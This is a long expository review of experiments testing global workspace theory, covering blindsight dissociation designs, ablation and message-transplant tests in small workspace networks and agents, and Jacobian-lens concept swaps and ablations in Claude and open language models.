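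Lau's last argument places the burden of proof on researchers who invoke consciousness. In any mechanical system, a stronger signal allows more complicated processing, so they should first rule out this simpler explanation. He and three colleagues applied the same argument to animals, fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI in a 2026 paper in *Neuron*. According to its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, most supposed markers of consciousness track a general capacity for information processing, which may limit their use in deciding between theories.

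Lau is right that an experiment that confounds consciousness with signal strength can't establish that consciousness was responsible for the result, but it can't establish that signal strength was either. Chalmers makes this point about Michel's title. He says Michel's argument shows that existing evidence hasn't tied these functions to consciousness, and that a title such as "the evidence so far doesn't establish that consciousness does that" would have been harder to dispute. Michel calls this a fair point, but adds that he has positive evidence that some functions occur without consciousness.

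### Dissociation designs and the circularity

Persaud and Cowey raised the contrast in GY's blind field instead of holding signal strength constant, and found that he did worse. Schwitzgebel's objection is about removing part of consciousness by holding signal strength fixed, so it doesn't apply to this result. Interpreting the result doesn't require assuming that GWT is false, and supporters of GWT can accept it.

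The result is also some evidence against the component picture. If signal strength always contributed to the benefits of consciousness, more of it should have helped GY at least a little. A supporter of the component picture could reply that signal strength helps only in combination with the other components, as longer leg bones might not help someone whose knees don't bend. That is possible, but the supporter would then have to accept that signal strength without the other components can be useless or even harmful.

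Ruling out the possibility that a rise and fall in errors explains the difference between GY's two fields requires comparing them at equal levels of simple localisation, which means matching performance again. Overcontrol is much less of a worry here, though. If discriminability is part of consciousness or one of its effects, matching it should make the two fields more alike, so it would be hard to blame overcontrol for any difference that remained. If the difference vanished, the result would be ambiguous.

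Matching performance between the two fields can still introduce another difference, because the experimenters would have to use higher contrast in the blind field. That might pull GY's answers more strongly towards the pattern's real location. They could check by showing the same high contrast in his normal field. If he still named the opposite location correctly, a stronger pull would be a less likely explanation for a difference between the fields, though his brain damage might make the pull harder to resist on one side than on the other.

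Dissociation designs therefore avoid the circularity only for abilities that a strong unconscious signal makes worse. Overriding a reflex is a good candidate because the signal triggers the reflex. Planning, remembering an event and reasoning probably aren't, because a better signal should help with these whether or not it is conscious. If consciousness and a stronger signal both improve an ability, this design can't separate their effects.

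Healthy people would also have to remain unaware of the stimulus as the signal gets stronger, which is hard to achieve with a mask. Experimenters would need to check their awareness with reports, and people's criterion for saying "seen" might shift as the stimuli became clearer. GY avoids much of this difficulty because his brain damage keeps his awareness low even at high contrast, but the best example of the design therefore comes from one patient.

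## Ablation and message-swapping tests in networks and agents built with a workspace

Researchers who build an artificial network with a workspace can train twenty copies of it, switch off the workspace in each one and record every internal message, so they don't have to depend on a single patient like GY. These experiments study access, and none of the researchers below claims that their network experiences anything.

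Confounds remain in tests of these networks. A network with a workspace may do better because it is larger or has more memory. If it fails when the workspace is removed, it may just have lost its only source of some information.

### Building a workspace into a network

A network with a workspace usually has several modules, which are smaller networks with their own internal states and often their own inputs. At each step, every module writes a message, a list of numbers. The messages compete for a small shared store, and all the modules receive the store's contents before the next step. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the strengths of its connections), so the modules learn what to write and how to respond to what they read.

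In 2022, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues built an influential network that replaced direct messages between pairs of modules with a shared workspace, and they reported gains on several tasks. In 2024, Rousslan Dossa and colleagues built a workspace into an agent that used several kinds of sensory input to act in a simulated environment. More recent projects start from pretrained networks. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions one from 2025 that linked a vision network and a language network through a shared workspace, and one from 2026 that added a workspace to language models.

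*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) notes that researchers have judged trained workspaces by how well the system performs and by ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component to see what fails. Both methods can show that a workspace helps, but neither shows what the network does with it.

### Capacity-matched baselines and ablation

A capacity-matched baseline is a comparison system with the same resources as the system under test. Suppose a network with a workspace has 1.2 million parameters and gets 85% of answers right, while a network without one has 1 million parameters and gets 80%. If the plain network reaches 84% when the researcher adds 200,000 parameters, the workspace accounts for at most 1 point of the 5-point difference. Parameters are the easiest resource to match, but memory and computation matter too, since a network that exchanges four rounds of messages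 before answering has more chances to correct errors than one that answers in a single pass.

Matching memory raises the worry about overcontrol again, because the workspace is partly a store and a baseline with equally good memory shows only what broadcasting adds. That comparison is reasonable, as long as the researcher doesn't conclude from it that workspaces are useless. Several baselines would be better: one in which each module keeps a private store, one in which messages pass between pairs of modules, and one in which every message gets equal weight instead of competing. Matching parameters seems harmless, because nobody thinks being conscious of something consists of having more connections.

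Ablation avoids the problem of unequal size, since the researcher tests the same trained network with and without its workspace. But the workspace may be a module's only source of some information, so a drop in performance after ablation may only show that the module no longer gets that information. Cutting someone's optic nerves stops them from naming letters, even though the optic nerve isn't a global workspace. Ablation also resembles the strongest kind of mask, because it removes the signal completely.

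If a network's workspace is always intact during training, training does not require the network to learn another way to do the task, so it may perform worse after ablation than its remaining information would allow.

### Phua's workspace agents

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, ran ablations on small agents that move around a grid. The simplest agent reacts only to what it currently sees. A second has a recurrent memory of 64 units, which carries information from one step to the next. A third adds a workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each. A fourth also has a self-model, which uses the state of the workspace, the recurrent memory and the agent's intended action to estimate whether that action is right. All four learned by imitating a program that knew the correct moves. For the main comparisons, Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting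 points.

In the experiment on GWT, each agent saw two brief cues, a colour and a type of object. It then moved around an empty room and had to report first one cue and then the other. Phua sent the cues only to the workspace and tested the agents with all four slots, with two, and with none.

| Active slots | Both reports correct | Correct action, averaged over steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 90.7% |
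| 2 | 28.1% | 44.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 12.7% |

The two agents without a workspace chose the correct action on about 16% and 15% of steps, close to the 14% expected from picking at random from seven actions. These agents never received the cues, and Phua acknowledges that they were guessing. The recurrent agent might well have held two cues in its 64 units if it had been given them, so the workspace's large apparent advantage can't show that broadcasting is better than ordinary memory. The result with no slots has the same explanation.

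Comparing four slots with two is more informative, because the cues reach the agent by the same route in both cases. An agent with two slots can still lose one of two cues to later items, because it puts each new item in the first empty slot and overwrites the first slot when none is empty. When Phua showed distracting stimuli after a cue, the agent with four slots kept a trace of the cue through four distractors, while the agent with two slots had lost it by the second.

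So these agents need storage, but a private memory with the same number of slots might have failed in the same way. Phua also points out that nothing competes to enter this workspace. Phua describes the capacity cuts as interventions after training. If so, an agent that had learned to read four slots then had only two, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The drop is clear, but Phua gives its standardised size as 9.70 in one place and 1.65 in another. The published averages fit the larger figure.

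Phua compares another result to ignition. Using five copies of the agent, Phua tested whether a decoder could read the stimulus from the agent's internal state while the agent couldn't report it. The decoder failed with no slots and did about equally well with one, two, three or four. But its score was 0.51 above a shuffled baseline, on a scale where chance is about 0.5 and perfect decoding is 1, so it was already at the ceiling with one slot and couldn't improve with more. A test for ignition would also have to vary the strength of the input, and Phua varied only the amount of storage.

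### The self-model and the noise

In another experiment, the agent had to tell two noisy cues apart and then state its confidence. Removing the self-model barely lowered accuracy, from 88.5% to 88.2%. The agent's confidence had been higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 92% of the time, but after the removal this fell to chance (50%) in all 20 copies. Phua calls this a synthetic version of blindsight.

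Performance is very well matched between the two conditions, which use the same trained network. But Phua had wired the confidence output to read only from the self-model, and the action output to read directly from the workspace. Removing the self-model was therefore bound to make confidence uninformative and leave the action unchanged. The agent's confidence stayed at about 0.54 whatever it saw. The experiment confirms that the wiring works, but it can't show that an agent needs a self-model to judge its own accuracy. A simple statistical summary of the agent's internal state was only about 5 points worse than the self-model at predicting correctness.

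"Blindsight" also seems the wrong comparison. The agent is more like the patients with prefrontal damage who had poor metacognitive sensitivity.

In a third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace slots just before the agent read them. The agent without a self-model fell from 100% to 75% accuracy when the noise was 4% as large as the normal variation in the slots. The agent with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was 50% as large. Phua concludes that broadcasting amplifies noise as well as information, and that something in the agent with a self-model counteracts this.

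The fragility is real, and two standard ways of making networks more robust didn't help. But to show that broadcasting causes the fragility, Phua would have to add the same noise to the same information in an agent that stores that information without broadcasting it. The closest attempt used a recurrent agent that could see the cues and had a self-model but no workspace. Its accuracy fell to 75% when the noise was about 6% as large as the normal variation, so it was fragile too. But it was only 80% accurate without any noise, so a drop of five percentage points was enough to reach 75%.

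The self-model doesn't explain the robustness either. When Phua switched it off and let the agent act directly from the workspace, the agent was still robust. The two kinds of agent also differed in size, and only the one with a self-model had been trained to predict its own mistakes. Phua leaves baselines with matched parameters to future work. In a smaller test with five copies of the agent, two of those with a self-model dropped to 75% at a noise level of about 17%, so the robustness may be less reliable than the main result suggests.

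### Relay and recombination

He and Wu designed a test of what a network does with a message after receiving it. In an example with two modules, the source stores who is holding each object, and the receiver stores where each person is. The receiver has to answer the question "Where is the football?"

The modules could produce the answer in two ways. In recombination, the source sends "Jeff" and the receiver looks up where Jeff is. In relay, the source has already worked out the whole answer and sends "room", which the receiver repeats. In both cases, the network gives the right answer and fails if the researcher cuts the connection. He and Wu think that only recombination is the kind of computation GWT describes, because the receiver combines the broadcast with its own knowledge.

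He and Wu tell them apart by running the network on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and inserting the source's message from the donor run into the recipient run.

| | Who has the football | Where Jeff is | Where Bill is | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jeff | Room | Hospital | Room |
| Donor | Bill | Not needed | Kitchen | Kitchen |

If the receiver doesn't use the transplanted message, it will still answer "room". If it only relays the message, it will give the donor's answer, "kitchen". If it combines the message with its own records, it will take "Bill" from the message, look up his location in those records, and answer "hospital". This third answer, which He and Wu call the hybrid answer, isn't correct for either input, so the network is unlikely to produce it by copying.

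The transplant can distinguish relay from recombination only if the donor is chosen so that the two produce different answers. If Bill were in the hospital in both inputs and only the holder of the football differed, both would produce "hospital", and the transplant would show only that the message had some effect.

A transplant also avoids one of the main problems with masking and ablation, which is that they can weaken the signal. It changes the message's content but keeps its strength normal, because the network produced the message for another input. If the output changes as predicted, a weaker signal can't be the reason.

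Relaying an answer computed elsewhere isn't obviously a failure by GWT's standards. When someone says "it's in the kitchen", their speech system may only be putting another system's answer into words, and a defender of the theory could count that as access for report. The test shows where the computation happened. This matters because GWT claims that broadcasting lets specialised circuits combine their information, which requires at least some of the computation to happen after the broadcast.

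### Four tests of a trained workspace

He and Wu applied the idea to AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It answers questions about tiny worlds with four objects, four people and four places. One of its modules can read only the records of who holds what, and another only the records of where people are. Two more modules have no records and only compete for the workspace. For each word or word fragment of an answer, the modules go through four rounds of reading, writing and receiving the broadcast, which is a weighted mixture of their messages:

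broadcast = w₁ × message₁ + w₂ × message₂ + w₃ × message₃ + w₄ × message₄

The network learns the weights, which add up to 1 or less because some of the weight can go to an empty message. The output comes from the receiver's own state and what the receiver last read from its records. The workspace has no direct path to the output, so a message can matter only if the receiver uses it. He and Wu trained four main copies only on the final answers, not on which messages to send.

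The first test is ablation, which switches off the workspace by setting its broadcast to zero. With the workspace on, the four models answered 98% of the questions that needed both sets of records and 99% of those that needed only one. With it off, they lost 69 to 78 percentage points on the first kind and at most 2.3 on the second. The second kind serves as a control, showing that ablation didn't simply break the network. On questions that needed both sets, a perfect guesser with access only to the receiver's records would have scored 46% to 53%, but the ablated models scored only 21% to 27%. In similar models with less training, replacing the broadcast with an average or random message did about as much damage as zeroing it, so the zeros alone probably don't explain this shortfall, and the models had apparently come to rely on the workspace.

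The second test transplanted a message from a donor. This raised the share of hybrid answers from 0.4% of 2,048 cases to 97.2%. With the transplant, the models gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%. Replacing a message with an identical copy had no effect, and neither did transplanting one in the last round, when no module would read it.

The third test examines whether the message "Bill" works by changing the receiver's query, a list of numbers that determines which record the receiver retrieves. If so, restoring the old query while leaving "Bill" in place should bring back the original answer, and it did in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Inserting the query that "Bill" had produced while leaving the "Jeff" message in place should give the same answer as the full transplant, and it also did in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the query left 93% to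 97% of the transplant's effect in place.

In the fourth test, He and Wu trained two copies of a variant of the network in which one source sent messages to three receivers, which stored people's locations, their colours and what they had access to. After they transplanted one message, all three receivers gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% before. This test is the closest of the four to GWT's idea of a broadcast, because the same message led to a different lookup in each receiver.

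### Equal accuracy from different computations

To check that their test doesn't always find recombination, He and Wu ran it on four reference systems that they had built to work in a known way. In the two relay systems, the part that produced the answer received only the source's message, so the source had to work out the answer. In the two recombination systems, the receiver had to look up the answer itself. All four systems answered every question correctly. After the transplant, the relay systems gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases, and the recombination systems gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024.

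With the channel off, the relay systems answered 27 and 62 of 1,024 questions correctly. The recombination systems, whose receivers still have their own records to guess from, answered 269 and 262. But accuracy fell sharply in both designs, and a researcher who didn't know how each was built couldn't have told them apart by the size of the drop.

He and Wu compared a more closely matched pair of models from the AFGW family. The two had the same architecture, starting point and amount of training, and in each, the source had access to both sets of records. While training one model, they scrambled the receiver's records of the answers so that only the source could work out the answer. They then tested both models with intact records on 512 new questions.

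| | Trained to relay | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the workspace on | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Gives the donor's answer after an ordinary swap | 512 | 512 |
| Answer after a swap with three possible outcomes | Donor's, in all 512 | Hybrid, in all 512 |

This is a machine counterpart of matched performance in people. The two models are about equally accurate and both depend heavily on the workspace, but they use it differently. The match also improves on Phua's comparisons in one important way, because both models have the same number of parameters, the same memory and the same computation for each answer. It isn't perfect, since the ablation scores were further apart on another set of questions, at 45 and 121.

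Like people, two models can score equally on one task and differ on another. When He and Wu changed the receiver's records after training, the control's answers followed the new records in all 1,171 informative cases, while the relay model's answers followed them in none.

Scrambling the receivers' records in only a quarter of the relevant training examples was enough to produce relay. Four more models trained this way gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Relay was also possible in another eight models, because one module could read both sets of records, but their training data were normal and all eight recombined.

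He and Wu also trained two models of a different design that hardly used their broadcast. Each had four modules, a competition and a broadcast to every module, but one module could read all the records. Both models answered all the test questions correctly. Swapping in another input's broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers, and zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 correct. Anyone assessing these models from a list of components would have concluded that they had a working global workspace.

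### When there is a second route

Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. He and Wu added a direct link between the two modules that read records, and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples so that the network could learn to use either route. The two models they trained this way answered about 71% of 512 questions correctly.

When He and Wu zeroed the workspace, the models lost only 22 and 6 answers. But a transplant through the workspace moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, while random changes of the same size moved 3 and 2. From the zeroing result alone, a researcher who didn't know about the link might conclude that the workspace did almost nothing. When He and Wu instead replaced the broadcast with one from another input, the models, which had been trained with a silent workspace but not a misleading one, lost 96 and 84 answers.

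A small loss after ablation is weak evidence that a network doesn't use its workspace. The same caution applies to patients who seem normal after losing part of the prefrontal cortex, since other areas may have taken over its work. A transplant is more sensitive because it leaves the usual route in place and tests whether the content has an effect, but it still doesn't measure how much the workspace contributes when both routes agree.

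### Limits of a 6.9-million-parameter model

AFGW is tiny compared with current language models, and its world is much simpler than ordinary language. The tests are so clear because He and Wu decided which records each module could read and which module would answer each type of question, so they could list every route a message might take. The main models still handled worlds twice as large as those they had trained on, where a transplant produced the hybrid answer in 95% of cases.

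The tests also aren't specific to a global workspace. When He and Wu gave every message a fixed, equal weight, so that nothing competed for access, the models still recombined. In another version, which had no shared workspace and let each receiver read the other modules' messages directly, a transplant still produced the hybrid answer in about 400 of 512 cases. The method is therefore useful for many kinds of network, but a 97% hybrid rate is evidence that a module uses what it receives, and only indirect evidence for GWT. Limited capacity, competition and ignition need separate tests, and He and Wu suggest extending their approach to some of these.

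They also tried the transplant on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model more than 200 times larger than AFGW. The model first named the owner of an object and then had to look up that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This is encouraging for the method, though the effect was much less complete than in AFGW. It isn't evidence that Qwen has a workspace, because He and Wu already knew the name had to carry the information. For a candidate workspace found inside a trained model, such as the J-space, researchers first have to work out what carries a message and which parts of the model read it.

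### Agents made of language models

Some developers build a workspace out of several calls to a language model, with written text as the broadcast. He and Wu list two recent examples, the Unified Mind Model (2025) and the Global Workspace Agents (2026), and note that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that agents of this general kind may meet GWT's conditions.

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) describes the second of these in detail. In each cycle, an attention agent first decides what to retrieve from long-term memory. A generator then proposes several thoughts, a critic scores each from −5 to +5, and a fourth agent picks the winner and decides whether to answer or think again. The winning thought goes into a shared short-term memory that the agents read in the next cycle. If the decision is to answer, a fifth agent puts the winning thought into words.

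Shang argues that this design should stop agents from falling into repetitive agreement, but reports no experiment with it. The paper therefore has no baseline and gives no evidence that the workspace helps.

A fair experiment would have to account for a lot of extra computation. One cycle takes four calls to a language model, and the final answer takes one more:

calls = 4 × cycles + 1

Three cycles take 13 calls, not counting any needed to summarise a full memory. If the shared text is 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and each of the four agents reads most of it in each cycle, the system reads roughly 24,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for a single call. Many systems would probably do better with 12 times as much reading and several chances to catch a mistake.

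A capacity-matched baseline would have the same language model draft, criticise and revise its answer in a single thread, using 13 calls, about as many tokens as the workspace agents and the same long-term memory. It should also copy Shang's rule for increasing the randomness of the generator's output when the system's recent thoughts become too similar, because more varied drafts could improve the answer even without broadcast. If the workspace agents still did better, the way they share information would be a more plausible explanation for the difference.

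Such a system's self-reports would be an even worse measure. Shang's standing instructions describe it, in the first person, as "a thinking mind with genuine curiosity about the world". If it reported having thoughts or interests, the instructions would be enough to explain the report, whether or not the broadcast had any effect.

The transplant would be easy because the messages are plain text. A researcher could replace the winning thought in one run with the winning thought from another and see what the agents do next. But Shang's generator, critic and final judge all receive the same shared context, so any of them could work out the whole answer alone, as the module with all the records did when He and Wu's workspace went unused. To test whether the agents combine what they know, the researcher would first have to give them different information, for example by telling one agent who has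 the football and another where everybody is.

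## Tests for a workspace inside trained language models

Unlike He and Wu's network, Anthropic's Claude language models have no built-in workspace, so researchers have to find a candidate before they can test it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) proposed the J-space, a set of internal directions that, on average, make a model more likely to say particular words. They found that Claude depends on the J-space for flexible reasoning and much less for routine processing, as GWT would predict.

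But many of their flexible tasks are also longer, harder, or more open-ended than the routine ones, so the model might fail at them first no matter which part of it a researcher damaged.

### The Jacobian lens

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, for each token it reads. Each layer adds something to the state. The model uses the final layer's state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token it produces is usually one with a high score.

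Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what the state at an earlier layer disposes the model to say. They calculated how a tiny change to that state would alter the final state, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such effects is a Jacobian. They averaged the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the final state ÷ change in this layer's state)

Combining J with the model's vocabulary scores gives one direction for each token. Adding a little of the "Italy" direction to the state makes the model slightly more likely, in an average context, to output "Italy" now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space contains every combination of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's state.

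Because the lens averages effects across contexts, it misses directions whose effects cancel out. Suppose a push along one direction changes the score for "Italy" by 2 units in each of three contexts, while a push along another changes it by 3, −3 and 0. The average size of the effect is 2 in both cases, but the second direction's positive and negative effects average to 0.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express the lens's preferences as a product:

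strength in the lens = average size of effect × steadiness across positions × consistency across contexts

The last two factors run from 0 to 1. In the example, consistency is 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the formula predicts what the lens picks out in small two-layer transformers. They didn't test it on a large language model, and they take no position on whether the J-space is a workspace.

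A representation that has the same effect in many contexts is a good candidate for one that many circuits share, so the lens is a sensible way to look for a workspace. But some of the J-space's apparent flexibility may come from selecting for consistent effects. The lens could miss widely used information whose effect depends on the context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the averaged effects are concentrated between nearby tokens and at a few positions, so the lens may favour what the model is about to say.

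Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long discuss selection by the lens in a commentary that Anthropic invited. Selection can't explain everything, though. Gurnee and colleagues chose the "France" direction for its effect on whether the model says "France", not on which capital city it names, so they could still learn something by testing the effect on the capital.

### Swapping one concept for another

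To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, then swapped the two amounts at every token, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

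They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps, like He and Wu's transplants, have an advantage over ablations because they test for a particular new answer rather than just worse performance. General damage might stop the model from answering "8", but it would rarely make "6" the top choice.

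A swap could still succeed for the wrong reason if the "ant" direction contains a little of "6", because the swap would then insert the answer directly. In He and Wu's terms, the later layers would be relaying an answer instead of recombining "ant" with the model's stored information about legs. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves, "8" for "6", at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

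They also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's state over prompts that implied the same concept, subtracted the average for all the concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside usually held only 10–15% of the variance. Across 90 questions, swapping the part inside redirected the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also kept the concept from getting back into the J-space at later layers, swapping the remainder redirected the answer only 6% of the time.

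So the smaller part had the larger effect, which is hard to explain by the size of the signal. It may still have been the stronger signal for the rest of the network, because the next layer can amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. A researcher could control for that by matching the two parts on their effect after amplification. But according to GWT, amplification is part of what a workspace does, so this would clearly be overcontrol.

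### Two replications on an open model

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) describes an attempt to replicate Anthropic's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of shared working memory, but he takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

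In his team's tests, swapping multilingual concepts worked, and swapping the item the model had chosen to report had a weak effect in the right direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

That last result raises the worry about relaying again. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. A model might combine something like "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris in a single step. Swapping France for China would still change the answer. The depth difference in Claude counts against this explanation for that model, but it hasn't been ruled out for Qwen.

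Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran a larger set of tests on the same Qwen model and on two smaller models that pass information through the same layers several times. Their two-step results also show why baseline accuracy matters:

| Model | Correct without a swap | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63% | 52% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48% | 29% |
| Huginn-0125 | 28% | 6% |

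The models that were worse at the questions were also harder to redirect. A model that can't work out how many legs a spider has probably can't work it out for an ant either, so a failed swap is weak evidence about its workspace. Wang and Reid therefore attribute Huginn's low score partly to a lack of ability. Qwen's 52% is close to Haiku's 54%, but this doesn't resolve Nanda's objection, because a swap that inserted the answer directly would also count as a success.

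### Why swaps fail

GWT predicts that many circuits can use the same content. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The same swap should produce a different but correct answer to each question. It did in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Wang and Reid got 42% on Qwen.

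Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens beforehand. Countries were the most strongly represented and swapped most reliably, and number words were the weakest and swapped poorly. This is partly a consequence of how the swap works, because it can only move as much of a concept as it finds. Here are two imaginary cases, with the amount of the old concept followed by the amount of the new one:

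| | Before | After a swap | After a double-strength swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly represented | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | −5, 10 |
| Weakly represented | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 2 |

The weakly represented concept gets a weak replacement, which even at double strength is weaker than the one the strong concept gets from an ordinary swap. When the researchers doubled the strength, successes rose to 101, so some of the failures were probably due to a weak intervention.

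The other 91 failures are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that don't match the tokens for "three" or "four". Setting the new concept to the same amount in every trial would at least remove the difference in strength. If number words still failed, the researchers could look for better directions before concluding that the model handles numbers elsewhere.

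If a concept is weakly represented, a failed swap doesn't show that a task bypasses the workspace, just as a failure with a masked word proves little when the signal is weak.

### Several tasks with the same passage

Gurnee and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the underlying information the same. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose language was obvious but never stated, and set four kinds of task:

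| Task | Example | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Name the language | "French" |
| Flexible inference | Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continuation | Write what comes next | Still fluent Spanish |
| Anomaly detection | Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

They used eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap changed nearly every answer in the first two and had little effect in the other two.

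Of their experiments, this one is the closest to a matched-performance design. The model did all four tasks well and the information was the same, so the routine tasks can't have survived the swap merely because the model was better at them to begin with. But the sample was only eight passages, so even if a swap changed none of the continuations, the true rate of change could still be as high as 31%.

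The researchers also made the swap only at the words of the question, so the passage's own words still carried "Spanish". Later tokens in a transformer can draw on any earlier token, so when the model continued the passage it could still get the right language from the passage itself. The result is good evidence that reports depend on the J-space at the question, but weaker evidence that continuation doesn't use the J-space at all, because the researchers left it unchanged at the passage's words.

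Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers showed the model 11 passages with lines of similar length and asked it to continue the text, to say how many characters a line had, or to give the first letter of that number's name. This time they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position. In one example, the reported count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the model still broke its lines in the same place.

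However, when the model was only continuing the text, there were almost no numbers in the lens to swap. The model must have been tracking line length, since it broke its lines at about the right point, but apparently not along the directions for number words. So although this experiment applied the swap at every position, it had almost nothing to change in the routine task. The language experiment didn't have that problem, but it left some positions unchanged. A stronger test would swap the language throughout the passage as well as the question. If the continuation stayed in Spanish, that would be good evidence that it doesn't rely on the J-space.

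Even that test would need to account for the model's original odds. Suppose a swap multiplies the odds of French over Spanish by 50 in both tasks. If the odds originally favoured "Spanish" by 20 to 1 when the model named the language, its answer will change to "French". If they favoured a Spanish continuation by 20,000 to 1, they will still favour Spanish by 400 to 1. The swap had the same effect on the odds in both tasks, but a researcher who only counts changed answers would conclude that it did not affect continuation. The original odds can differ this much even when accuracy on both tasks is nearly perfect, so the size of the shift in the odds would be a better measure.

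### Removing the strongest J-space directions

To find out what the J-space does in general, Gurnee and colleagues ablated it in Sonnet 4.5. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions. They tested three strengths of ablation, which differed in how many layers it covered, on fourteen tasks:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest level | Multiple-choice general knowledge, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
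| Large | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
| Larger without written reasoning than with it | School arithmetic problems, answered directly or with the working written out |

On the tasks with a large effect, Sonnet did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, while simpler classification, comparison and recall can work without it. Anthropic put it more strongly for general readers, writing that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

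A simpler explanation is that tasks with more steps have more chances to go wrong. Suppose ablation reduces the chance of getting each step right from 0.98 to 0.80, whatever the step involves, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The ablation harms every step equally, but the four-step task loses 51 points and the one-step task only 18. These scores could mislead a researcher into thinking that the longer task needs a special mechanism. Equal damage can also lower accuracy more on a hard task than on an easy one when both have a single step, as with the masks and distractions discussed earlier.

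The number of steps doesn't fully explain why ablation hurt two-step questions more than one-step tasks. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. If 5% of answers were still right and the two steps were equally vulnerable, each step would have succeeded about 22% of the time, so accuracy on one-step tasks should have fallen sharply too.

Ablating the J-space impaired performance on trivia, and many trivia questions ask for a single fact. This is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. The general-knowledge test that ablation didn't impair also requires facts, but it is multiple choice. Nearly all the unimpaired tasks involve choosing an option, giving a label or copying words from a passage, while the impaired tasks mostly require the model to produce the answer itself.

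The number of possible answers could greatly affect how much an ablation lowers accuracy. Suppose ablation lowers d′ from 5 to 3.5 in the standard signal detection model. Accuracy then falls from over 99% to about 98% with four options, but from about 95% to 60% with 1,000 equally plausible candidates. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test might therefore stay high even if the ablation had considerably damaged the language model's memory for facts.

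The ablation may also have favoured tasks with no hidden steps. Gurnee and colleagues didn't remove any token that was among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from speaking. This exemption protects the answer to a one-step question when the model is about to give it, but not "spider" in the question about legs, because the model isn't about to say that word. The exemption was reasonable for studying silent reasoning, but it makes silent steps more vulnerable to the ablation than spoken ones.

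### Arithmetic with and without written reasoning

The arithmetic results are some of the best evidence against an explanation based only on the number of steps. The problems were the same in both conditions, but ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working, which doesn't reduce the number of steps and may add some. If ablation lowered each step's success rate from 0.98 to 0.80, accuracy on a solution with eight written steps would fall from 85% to 17%.

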